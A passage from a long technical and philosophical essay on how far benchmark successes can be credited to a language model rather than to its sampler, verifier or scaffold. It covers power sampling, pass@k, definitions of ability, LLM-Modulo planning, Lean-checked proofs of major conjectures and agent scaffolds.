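| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.10% | 73.45% | 84.37% |
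| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 75.98% | 78.53% | 89.26% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15% | 49.65% | 59.27% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 10.00% | 9.58% | 23.13% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.00% | 16.67% | 26.67% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.58% | 13.75% | 22.92% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 20.83% | 20.42% | 26.25% |

On MATH-500, power sampling gained 2.35 to 3.50 points, or 18% to 27% of the gain from training. On the AIME, it gave no consistent gain and stayed about 6 to 14 points behind the trained models. The one clear improvement, for Qwen3-4B on the 2025 contest, raised the score no higher than the 13.33% from greedy decoding.

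The MATH-500 gains are much smaller than the 25 points that Karan and Du reported, but much of the difference comes from the baseline. Karan and Du measured from a temperature of 1, at which their models did badly. Their gains were between 3 and 8 points when measured from a temperature of 1/4.

Power sampling probably works better on easier benchmarks because the solutions to which the model assigns high probability are more often right there. About 71% of Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers are correct, so favoring its high-probability solutions more consistently removes some occasional errors. On the AIME, about 90% of its answers are wrong, and sharpening can make a wrong solution more likely. The coverage results support this explanation. With eight attempts per MATH-500 problem, power sampling solved 400 problems at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408. Only two were solved by power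 sampling alone, so the gain came mostly from greater reliability on problems the model could already solve.

The method also had trouble with long answers. On the AIME, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Once a text starts to repeat itself, each further repetition is highly predictable, so a method that favours probable text can favour repetitive text.

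Zhang and colleagues also had the base model, Qwen3-4B, write each answer, but replaced its most probable next token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on 120 AIME problems. Using the base model's own most probable token at those positions recovered much less. At least for this model, most of the gain came from a small number of tokens that the base model did not rank first.

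This doesn't prove that the base model lacked the relevant ability, since part of the gain was available without training. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its score from 10.00% to 13.23%, which is 35% of the gain from training. That helped more on these problems than power sampling, which uses many times as much compute as an ordinary answer.

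Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), whose paper is also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that restarting a solution from a random point usually changes details and seldom reconsiders the overall approach. If the choice between two proof strategies comes at token 20 of a 1,000-token solution, a random restart revisits it only about 2% of the time. Their sampler restarts where the model's uncertainty suddenly rises. They report consistent gains over earlier samplers and RL-trained models on four benchmarks, including the 2026 AIME.

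That result is good evidence against a general claim that power sampling fails on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues kept the original random cuts and number of blocks and revisions, but raised the limit on answer length from 3,072 tokens to 8,192. This made each block longer, and Karan and Du had warned that longer blocks need more revisions. Too little searching may partly explain the failure on the 2024 and 2025 contests, although Talwar and colleagues' evidence suggests that getting closer to p^α wouldn't necessarily fix it.

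### A theoretical advantage for verification

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that methods with access to verification can improve faster than methods without it. Despite the paper's title, this result does not rule out power sampling, because "verifier-free" there means training a model to imitate expert solutions, such as the written reasoning of a stronger model. The methods with verification instead learn from grades on the model's own attempts.

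Let H be the number of tokens available for an answer and n the number of training examples. A solution scores higher the sooner it reaches the right answer. In the worst case, imitation falls short of the best comparable expert by at least an amount proportional to H/√n, while a simple method with verification falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows like √H and the second stays roughly constant. Multiplying both the token limit and the training data by 100 would make the gap between the two about ten times as large.

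The proof assumes that the base model's correct solutions vary, for example in length, so that an imitator can't easily tell which features to copy. It also assumes that the base model has a reasonable chance of producing solutions clearly better than its average. When Setlur and colleagues made the solutions more uniform in an artificial task, imitation did better than learning from a trained verifier.

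The second condition means that verification also relies on what the base model can already produce. The upper limit on the shortfall is inversely proportional to the chance of a better-than-average solution, so the limit is 50 times as high when that chance is one in 500 as when it is one in ten. The theorem gives a good reason to expect an advantage from using marks during training, but it doesn't cover a sampler that neither imitates an expert nor changes the weights.

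### Part of the model or a search procedure

The argument for treating power sampling as part of the model is that its target distribution depends only on the model's distribution p and the exponent α. Temperature also reshapes a model's probabilities, yet researchers routinely describe a score at a temperature of 0.6 as the model's score. Some definitions of ability likewise treat the sampler as a background condition.

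Correct answers do enter indirectly, because researchers use benchmark scores to choose the settings, but this adds very little information. Choosing the best of four thresholds supplies at most two bits for a whole benchmark, while an answer key supplies about 9 bits for the candy-hearts problem alone.

The argument for treating power sampling as a search procedure is that it does much more than an ordinary setting such as temperature. Temperature adds almost no computation, whereas the original power sampler generates about nine tokens for every one it returns. It keeps a draft, proposes changes and rejects many of them. The version by Ji and colleagues looks ahead at possible continuations before committing to a step. With an unlimited budget, such a search could return texts that the model would almost never write in ordinary use. Crediting the result to the model alone would then raise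 the same problem as an unlimited k in pass@k.

The search program supplies computation, but all the information it uses to prefer one continuation over another comes from the model. It is therefore reasonable to credit the model with the knowledge behind a correct solution, and to credit the model and its sampler together with the ability to return that solution reliably. Anyone reporting that reliability should also report how much computation the search used.

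After RLVR, the model's weights determine when it reconsiders a step, whereas in the original power sampler an outside program picks the place at random. On the AIME, the trained Qwen3-4B wrote about twice as many tokens per answer as its base model and used the word "Wait" 5.7 times per answer instead of 0.3. Training can also move an improvement from the sampler into the weights without a verifier. When Talwar and colleagues trained the instruction-following Qwen model on its own log-probabilities, it achieved the improvement in a single low-temperature sample, without a search program.

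## Where the model ends: definitions of ability

Whether a power sampler counts as part of a language model depends on how the model is defined. The trained network only returns scores for the next token, and a sampler uses them to choose one. The usual description of a language model as something that takes in text and returns text therefore includes a sampler. So does any test that requires a written answer, even if the sampler is only greedy decoding.

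In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) define the model as the scoring function, meaning its architecture and parameters. They treat the temperature, the sampling method, the prompt and even the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, as background conditions. They compare these conditions to the lighting in a room where Kevin, an imaginary expert, sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Poor light can make Kevin miss a forgery, but it doesn't take away his ability to spot one.

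This boundary fits how researchers work, since they change the sampler or the prompt and still call it the same model. Harding and Sharadin regard the choice of boundary as largely conventional, but suggest counting a feature of the model's surroundings as part of the model if every evaluation holds it fixed. By this rule, a filter that a company never switches off could count as part of the model, but temperature would not, because it varies from test to test. When the surrounding program becomes very complex, for example by chaining many calls to a model, they would treat the whole as a new model.

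Harding and Sharadin separate the background conditions from the success condition, which determines whether an output counts as a success. An answer key that only marks answers belongs to the success condition, so the rule should not cause trouble for mathematics tests, nearly all of which use one.

Pass@k fits this scheme in two ways. If the answer key picks one answer out of 500, the key is a background condition. If it only marks the answers, the success condition becomes "at least one of these 500 is right". That keeps the key out of the model's surroundings, but the test now measures the ability to write 500 answers that include a right one. This is close to the ability wanted by someone who can run a proof checker on the whole list, but not by someone who just wants to know how many residents own all four things.

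### A random generator that can do anything checkable

A model can fail under one set of conditions and succeed under another. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners therefore rely on what they call the orthodox analysis, according to which a model is able to do something if, under some set of background conditions, it does it reliably across a range of questions. This accounts for the common experience that a better prompt brings out an ability nobody had seen.

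To show why the definition needs the word "reliably", they describe UNIFORM, an imaginary generator that ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal probability. UNIFORM has some chance of writing anything a language model might write, so if one success were enough, it would have every ability that any language model has. They think it has very few abilities.

Harding and Sharadin don't discuss verifiers, but we can infer more from their text if we suppose that background conditions may include an oracle verifier and unlimited samples. A loop can then keep drawing from UNIFORM until the verifier accepts a sample. If the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and "73" is one of them, UNIFORM writes "73" and then stops about once in 900 million attempts. It writes a particular 200-token program about once in 10^895. Both waits are finite on average, so the loop eventually returns a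 right answer to every problem that has one the verifier can check. This is perfect reliability across questions, so the orthodox analysis implies that UNIFORM can win any mathematics contest and prove any theorem that has a proof in Lean.

Every language model assigns a nonzero probability to every text, so under this definition an untrained network would also have the same abilities on checkable tasks as the best current model.

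### Three repairs and their costs

One repair is to exclude verifiers from the background conditions, so that UNIFORM gets no help in picking out its rare successes. But this rule also excludes compilers and unit tests, and nobody doubts that programmers who use them can program. A narrower rule could exclude answer keys and allow tools that don't contain the answer. But this rule would allow Lean, and UNIFORM can prove theorems with just Lean and unlimited samples.

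Another fix is to limit the number of attempts. This stops UNIFORM from writing proofs, but it does less to prevent guessing when answers are short, as the AIME baselines showed. Any particular limit is also hard to justify. The best candidate comes from the reply by Yue and colleagues, who ask whether reinforcement learning could realistically find the success. The answer depends on the training method and the price of computing, so if computing became ten times cheaper, a model could gain abilities without any change to its weights.

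The remaining option is to require more of the outputs, for example by counting an answer only if the reasoning is sound. This works well against someone who just writes down numbers, but with unlimited samples UNIFORM also produces flawless derivations, and a verifier that reads the reasoning will accept them. The derivations are sound, but UNIFORM would have been just as likely to produce them in response to a question about cooking.

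In practice, limiting the number of attempts and checking the reasoning exclude UNIFORM, because it would almost never write a sound derivation within a thousand tries. This is a reasonable working standard, although the exact limit is arbitrary. A definition that explains what is wrong with UNIFORM has to consider how its outputs depend on the question.

### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin reject the orthodox analysis for a related reason: even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has seen them all before, with their labels. Their real example is BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. It largely relied on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the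 wrong answer.

Their alternative adapts an old idea about people, that someone can do whatever they would do if they tried. On their conditional analysis, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed when the best explanation of them is that they were directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying" for short, and don't claim that the model has intentions.

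They propose a behavioural test for trying, with two parts:

- The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task.
- The output should stay the same when the question changes in a way that doesn't matter.

A model that answers "What is 23 + 34?" by adding will give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to every question also gets the original sum right, but it still says 57 when 23 becomes 24. A model can respond to both changes as an adding model would and still get the sum wrong, just as people can try to add and make a mistake.

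To evaluate a model, researchers would collect outputs for many questions, discard those that fail a test chosen in advance, and see how often the rest succeed. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this won't always work. In translation, almost any change to the input matters. A model's behaviour may also fit several explanations, and researchers may then have to look inside the model.

### UNIFORM, sound reasoning and luck

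The test compares single outputs, but with ordinary sampling the output can change even when the question doesn't. A natural extension is to compare how probable an answer is before and after the question is changed. In the candy-hearts problem, raising the number of ring owners from 195 to 198 changes the right answer from 73 to 74, while replacing the garden spades with umbrellas doesn't affect it.

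Suppose that one model reaches the right answer once in 500 attempts by sound reasoning, and another does so just as often by luck, because it writes 73 and 74 equally often whatever the question. Their chances of answering 74 on a single attempt would be:

| Generator | 195 ring owners (right answer 73) | 198 ring owners (right answer 74) |
|---|---|---|
| UNIFORM | 1 in 900 million | 1 in 900 million |
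| Model with sound reasoning | almost zero | 1 in 500 |
| Lucky model | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |

Only the model with sound reasoning changes its answers to match the new version. With 5,000 samples of each version, both language models would write 74 about ten times on the new version. On the original, the lucky model would still write 74 about ten times, while the model with sound reasoning would almost never write it. The test can therefore separate rare skill from rare luck, but it takes thousands of samples, and the single success in 500 that started the argument isn't enough to tell them apart.

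Researchers have to take the samples before the selection step. If they looked only at the answer that an oracle verifier accepted, UNIFORM would pass, because the loop would return 73 for the original problem, 74 for the new version and 73 again with umbrellas. All of that sensitivity comes from the verifier. The same caution applies to a language model with a large k, since the filtered answers will fit the question even if the model contributes very little.

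UNIFORM also exposes a gap in the definition. It never tries, so the claim that it succeeds whenever it tries is vacuously true. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, a model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that it never attempts any. They mention that the definition could be amended to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. They measure availability by the probability of the texts that would count as performing the action. For UNIFORM that probability is negligible on any long task, so under the amended definition it lacks the ability to do such tasks. The amendment also makes ability partly a matter of degree.

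A model can also be lucky in a less obvious way than by writing numbers regardless of the question. In the octagon problem, a base model's wrong counts happened to add up to the right total. The model's answer may well change when the question does, in which case it counts as an attempt. But there is no reason for the errors to cancel again on a new version, so most of the model's attempts would fail and it still wouldn't have the ability under this analysis.

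### The other 499 answers

If the other 499 answers from the model with sound reasoning are also attempts at the problem, the model succeeds once in 500 tries. That isn't reliable by any ordinary standard, so on the conditional analysis the model lacks the ability under these conditions, however good its reasoning was in the one success.

However, some of the failures may not be attempts. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions, and it sometimes drifts into unrelated text. If 480 of the 500 outputs are like that, the model succeeds on one attempt in 20. It would succeed on half of its attempts only if 498 of the outputs weren't attempts. The analysis would then support crediting the model with the ability, but on the evidence of only two outputs. Harding and Sharadin also warn against ability claims when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

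Pass@k counts successes but doesn't show what the failures look like. Anyone using it as evidence of latent ability should therefore also read a sample of the failures, after deciding what counts as a real attempt. Otherwise they can too easily dismiss every wrong answer as not a real attempt.

A low success rate under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the ability is absent, because the definition requires only that some suitable conditions exist. If a better prompt or power sampling, neither of which needs an answer key, made the same model right most of the time, the model would have the ability. One success in 500 is a reason to look for such conditions, but it doesn't show that they exist.

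Training is harder to classify. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success doesn't directly count as the original's. But they think success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability, and they suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the amount of computing required. In the dispute over RLVR, this would replace a yes-or-no question with a measurable quantity. However, some new abilities are quick to learn, so a short training run doesn't prove that the original model already had the ability.

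They also set no general reliability threshold, because the right one depends on the ability. For harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, they note that any situation in which the model shows the ability may be a concern.

### Does one success prove ability?

Philosophers have long argued about whether a person's rare success shows ability. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2024) describes Susie, a small child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Many philosophers hold that ability requires control. On that view, Susie isn't able to hit the bullseye even when her dart lands there. Mandelkern argues that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it. People naturally say there is a 0.1% chance that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm, but if ability required control, the chance should be zero.

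This gives only weak support for crediting the model with its one success in 500. Mandelkern is concerned with a particular throw at a particular time, and says that doing something once obviously doesn't show that a person can do it in general. Claims about what a model can do are nearly always general. On this view, the base model was able to solve the candy-hearts problem on the attempt that worked, and there is a 0.2% chance that it will be able to on the next one.

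The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes a simple sense of being able to do something from a sense that involves control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so only in the simple sense. The entry also separates narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal constitution, from wide ones, which also depend on the surroundings. In those terms, a score that needs an answer key is evidence of a wide ability, though people who argue for latent ability treat it as evidence of a narrow one.

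Control and frequency can also come apart. Kikkert, in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, separates local control, which distinguishes using an ability from getting lucky, from the availability of an act across a variety of circumstances. Kikkert writes about people, but the distinction is useful for a model that is right once in 500 attempts, since it could get there in quite different ways:

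- It might choose the right approach once in 450 attempts and then finish correctly 90% of the time.
- It might need nine steps in a row and get each one right half the time, which works out at one success in 512.

In the first case, the model has good control once it has started well, but it doesn't reliably start well. In the second, every step depends partly on luck. Researchers could tell these cases apart by giving the model the opening of its own successful answer and resampling the rest. When Yang gave a trained model the openings of correct solutions to problems it had stopped solving, it still failed most of the time, so bad starts weren't the main problem there.

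### Aids that extend an ability and aids that raise a score

A definition that lets some aids count as background conditions still has to say which ones. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes to find out by taking the aid away. "Compensation" is Reynolds's word for help that extends an ability the system already has, and "contortion" for help that only inflates its score. Two invented systems show the difference. Both score 80% on recalling facts with full support:

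| System | Full support | Weakened support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on text cached in its input | 80% | 45% | 20% |
| Looks facts up in a database | 80% | 70% | 65% |

The database extends an ability, because most of the score remains without it, whereas the cached text mostly replaces one. As a rough standard, Reynolds treats losses of less than 20 percentage points at each step as a sign of compensation. A loss of more than 30 points when the support is weakened, or a near-total loss when it is removed, indicates contortion. Other criteria include whether the system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

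Hou's experiment, with 32 fixed answers per problem, lets us apply the point thresholds to a verifier. Flipping 10% of a perfect verifier's verdicts lowered the score by 24 points, which falls between the two thresholds. Flipping 30% lowered it by 48 points, which is clearly contortion. The classification therefore depends on how badly the researcher damages the verifier, and the proposal has no rule for how much damage is fair.

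How much credit the verifier deserves also depends on what replaces it. A majority vote over the same answers achieved about 45% of the perfect verifier's gain over no selection. By that comparison, the verifier was partly extending something the model could already do.

A deeper objection is that dependence on an aid doesn't determine who has the ability. Someone with very poor eyesight can't read without glasses, but the person is still the one reading. Reynolds recommends that systems be scored with weakened or minimal support. This is sensible for anyone who has to rely on a system when its support fails, but less convincing as a way to assign credit.

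### Which further abilities a success supports

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) explains why a fall in the score after an outside aid is removed doesn't show what the aid contributed. The aid might supply the finished answer, store something the model produced, or carry out part of the reasoning, and removing it could lower the score by the same amount in all three cases. For a base model that succeeds once in 500 attempts, losing an answer key and losing a proof checker would have the same effect on the score, although only the key contains the answer.

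Wu mainly asks what else a system can do, given that it has done one thing. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so they would answer every question about that map identically. If both then received reports on which of the 15 possible connections exist in a new area, one might draw a new map from the reports while the other kept using the old one. No test on the original map could reveal this difference, because using a map and making one are separate abilities.

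Wu extends the idea into a table of what different successes support:

| Established success | What it supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising something in varied forms | Recognising it across similar variations | Learning to recognise new things |
| Applying a rule or map by a sound method | Answering untested questions about it | Discovering the rule or map |
| Learning rules from full descriptions | Learning other rules from descriptions | Learning rules from examples |
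| Learning rules from sufficient examples | Learning similar rules from examples | Choosing which examples to ask for |
| Keeping what it learned after an interruption | Keeping it under similar conditions | Keeping it for longer or without the same support |

The system may still have the abilities in the right-hand column. Wu argues only that they don't follow automatically, and accepts that a known mechanism or further tests could establish them. The account is therefore safe but limited, since it can be used to challenge excessive claims about a model but not to show that the model falls short.

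In this account, anyone who claims an ability has to say who or what has it, for which tasks, and with what inputs and resources. Wu applies this to ARC, a set of puzzles whose rules must be worked out from a few examples. In one approach, a language model helps to generate candidate programs, and the system checks them against the examples before using one on a new case. Wu credits the success to the model, search, selection and interpreter together, because the result doesn't show that the model could do all of these jobs itself. Proposing a good candidate still counts as the model's own contribution.

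By the same reasoning, pass@k results support the claims that the model can propose a right answer within k samples and that the model with its sampler and answer key can return one. They don't support the claim that the model could pick out its own right answer or produce it on demand. Those abilities need separate evidence, such as a positive generation–verification gap on problems the model rarely solves.

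### When the model calls for help itself

Some philosophers go further and argue that an outside aid can be part of a mind. The standard example is Otto, who uses a notebook to look up what other people would remember. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask whether a language model could be extended in the same way. They connected GPT-3.5 to a database of 58 publications by Andy Clark, who helped introduce the idea of the extended mind. When a user asked a question, an app searched the database and added relevant passages to the prompt.

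Smart and colleagues conclude that the database isn't part of an extended model, mainly because the app starts the search. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the model receives whatever the app gives it. One could equally say that the model is part of the app's extended process. Smart and colleagues present their conclusion as uncertain, and they don't all agree on how much it matters who starts the search.

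If it matters whether the model itself uses the sampler and verifier, the usual pass@k test is a poor case for counting them as part of the model. The researchers' program starts every attempt and checks it against the answer key, and the model never receives the result. Even a theory that readily counts outside aids as part of a model would then exclude the verifier.

Smart and colleagues think models that decide for themselves when to search or use a tool avoid this objection. By the same argument, a model that chooses to run unit tests on its draft, reads the results and rewrites the code deserves more credit for the final program than it would if an outside script used the same tests to filter its drafts.

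## Crediting whole systems: planning, formal proof and agents

Language models often run inside a larger program that checks their drafts, sends back errors and decides when to stop. Crediting the whole system is natural because the user gets its combined output, but it leaves open how much each part contributed. That matters to anyone who wants to improve or restrict the system. Planning, formal mathematics and AI agents each provide some evidence about these contributions.

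### Planning with an outside checker

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, but can suggest plans to a system that checks them. They call this arrangement LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. The model translates the plan into whatever format the checking programs need.
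3. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether each action is possible at the point where it comes up. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise a controller turns the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

A system of this kind is sound if every plan it returns is correct. The hard critics guarantee this, even if the model generates random text. The system is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, which depends on whether the model can propose one. The share of problems solved within a fixed number of rounds is therefore evidence about the model, but the guarantee of correctness is not.

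In the early experiments, GPT-4 alone wrote correct plans for about 12% of problems on average. With a plan checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate reached 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on a set of delivery problems, but only about 10% on the disguised version of Blocksworld. The checker worked equally well on both versions of Blocksworld, so the difference came from the plans the model proposed.

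Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that, without a checker, it solved 97.8% of 600 small Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It solved 52.8% of the disguised version, on which no earlier model had reached 5%.

Whether this refutes the claim that language models can't plan by themselves depends on what counts as part of the model. Valmeekam and colleagues classify o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and guess that it combines a language model with a trained procedure for producing and selecting reasoning. If that procedure is part of the model, the claim stopped being true within a year. The claim can still be true if the procedure is an addition to a language model, but then it has little bearing on the products people use.

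They also put o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini into a loop with sound checkers, usually for at most ten rounds:

| Problems | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with checker | o1-mini alone | o1-mini with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 steps or more | 23.6% | 98.2% | 0.9% | 10.0% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 50% | 84% |
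| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 1.7% | 41.1% |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 1% | 3.5% |

On Sokoban, o1-preview and o1-mini scored almost the same without a checker but 31 points apart with one. Both used the same checker, so the filtered results showed a difference between the generators that was not visible in the single-attempt scores. Part of the gap may come from the number of rounds, since the researchers stopped when scores levelled off, after seven rounds for o1-preview and four for o1-mini.

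The Blocksworld result also suggests that o1-preview benefited from the checker's feedback. Eight independent attempts, each with a 23.6% chance of success, would solve about 88% of the problems if all were equally hard, and fewer otherwise, but the loop solved 98.2%. For GPT-4, by contrast, feedback on graph colouring had added little beyond the extra attempts.

A sound checker can't show that no plan exists. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. A checker would reject all 54 plans, but the loop would then keep prompting the model for new ones until it reached its round limit.

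Some of these problems can be solved without the model. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in the standard Blocksworld and delivery sets in about 0.12 seconds each. LLM-Modulo is more useful where people can write checks for a plan but have no program that can search for one.

These scores are two years old, and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores don't show how well current models plan without help. The distinction between soundness and completeness still applies because it doesn't depend on how good the model is.

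### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics is the clearest case in which the user has an oracle verifier. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI companies announced proofs of two well-known conjectures, and Lean had accepted both proofs. One was of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The other was of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials in many variables that can each be 0 or 1. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial has a low degree, always takes a value between 0 and 1 and isn't nearly constant, at least one variable has a substantial effect on its value. This implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need.

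Lean can check a proof without already having one, so a system that succeeds once in a million attempts can discard its failures and return the one valid proof. The failed attempts use more compute, but they don't make the proof less valuable to the user. Huang and colleagues objected that there is little reason to use a model on problems whose answers somebody already knows, but that objection doesn't apply here because nobody needs to know the proof in advance.

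People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right thing. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed shortly before the announcement:

- Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking?

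Computers can do most of this work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files of the proof, confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, and checked it with both Lean's kernel and an independently written one. None of these checks found an error. Matching the formal statement to the ordinary one takes human judgement, but Lean's library already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), so mathematicians didn't have to rely on one written for this proof.

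### Who contributed what to the two proofs

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the other proof with its own research system, which it describes in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026).

| Part | Riemann hypothesis | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture |
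|---|---|---|
| Human guidance | An expert guided the work for months and set the direction | PSI's staff built the system and ran it on the problem |
| Model | Claude | Instances of a non-public Anthropic model |
| Search | Repeated exchanges between the expert and Claude | PSI's research system, which had a complete proof on the third day |
| Checker | Lean accepted the finished proof | Lean accepted the first proof and a later, improved version |

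The human contribution to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was large. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then worked out much of the technical argument, including parts that drew on areas where Alpöge had little expertise. The two can most fairly be described as having found the proof together. Torres contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The AI system should get a much larger share of the credit for those results.

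The model's contribution is harder to separate from the search's in the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know what PSI's system contributed compared with the model inside it. It would help to give the model the same problem without PSI's system, and to run the system with a weaker model. Earlier mathematicians also deserve some credit, since PSI says that the proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others.

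A program that can check proofs can't necessarily find them. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in Lean's library by 2025, but having it there didn't produce a proof. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but produced a lesser result, which it then helped to formalise in Lean. A checker was available both times, so the later success must have come from something else, such as Alpöge's guidance, a better model, more searching or luck, and the two attempts alone can't show which.

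Even so, a checker can do more than pick out a finished proof. As with the 20-step task, a model that can retry each step that fails a check needs far fewer attempts than the same model needs to write the whole proof without an error. How much the checker adds therefore depends on whether the system uses it during the search or only at the end.

Acceptance by Lean also doesn't mean that anybody understands the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with help from several AI models, but the guide still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. By contrast, experts had already read and understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof when Aaronson wrote about it. Both systems should get credit for a correct proof, but explaining it clearly is a separate achievement.

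### Separating an agent's model from its scaffold

An agent's model runs inside other software, often called a scaffold or harness, which supplies the prompts, passes on tool calls and records earlier steps. Two studies from 2026 varied the model and the scaffold separately, and their results seem to conflict on which matters more.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested three language models, each with two scaffolds, in more than 25,000 runs. The runs covered scientific tasks, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown chemicals, in eight fields. They measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions from the same fields, then built a statistical model of which runs succeeded. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the task and its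 scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

Shares of variation depend on which alternatives the researchers include, so the scaffold's small share here doesn't show that scaffolds hardly matter. The two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model expressed its tool calls, while the three models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ríos-García and colleagues also treated the tools as part of the environment, so every combination of model and scaffold had the same ones. If they had compared agents with and without laboratory instruments, and counted the instruments as part of the scaffold, the scaffold's share would surely have been much larger.

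*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of the 89 tasks, depending on the scaffold.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The test questions were about what characters in a story believe or want, and the strong models could practise on 5% of the questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% on its own and 91% with the best scaffold. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% on its own, so the best scaffold helped far more than switching to the larger model.

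Qian and colleagues suggest that scaffolds mainly recover "latent competence" that the weaker model has but doesn't reliably use, but their data give a reason to doubt this. The scaffolds could include ordinary code that answered questions without calling the model, and in one run, which scored 88%, such code answered every question. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the code, so GPT-5.4-mini deserves no credit for that score. In the run that scored 91%, code answered 86% of the questions.

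They base their suggestion on the finding that scaffolds helped most where the model had the most room to improve. But code that replaces the model would produce the same pattern. If the code always scores 88%, a model that starts at 50% appears to gain 38 points and one that starts at 80% appears to gain 8, whether or not either model has latent ability. A better test would look only at the questions still answered by the model rather than the code.

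In an experiment that is more informative about the model, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run and let them continue. On tasks with a well-defined procedure, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. On tasks where the agents had to form and test hypotheses, it rose only when they received nearly the whole solution. This suggests that the models could often carry out a procedure once they had started well, but had difficulty with open-ended investigation throughout the task.

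### Why there may be no unique division of credit

The effect of a scaffold can depend on the model inside it. Qian and colleagues had the same five strong models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and for the more capable Gemini-3.5-flash. These are the average scores:

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini alone | GPT-5.4-mini with scaffold | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | Gemini-3.5-flash with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
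| BigToM | 50% | 89% | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 71% | 98% | 96% |

On Hi-ToM, which tests beliefs about other people's beliefs, the scaffolds helped the weaker model and slightly hurt the stronger one. The two models' scores differed by 25 points without a scaffold and by 4 points with one. Both figures are correct, so neither can be singled out as the model's true contribution.

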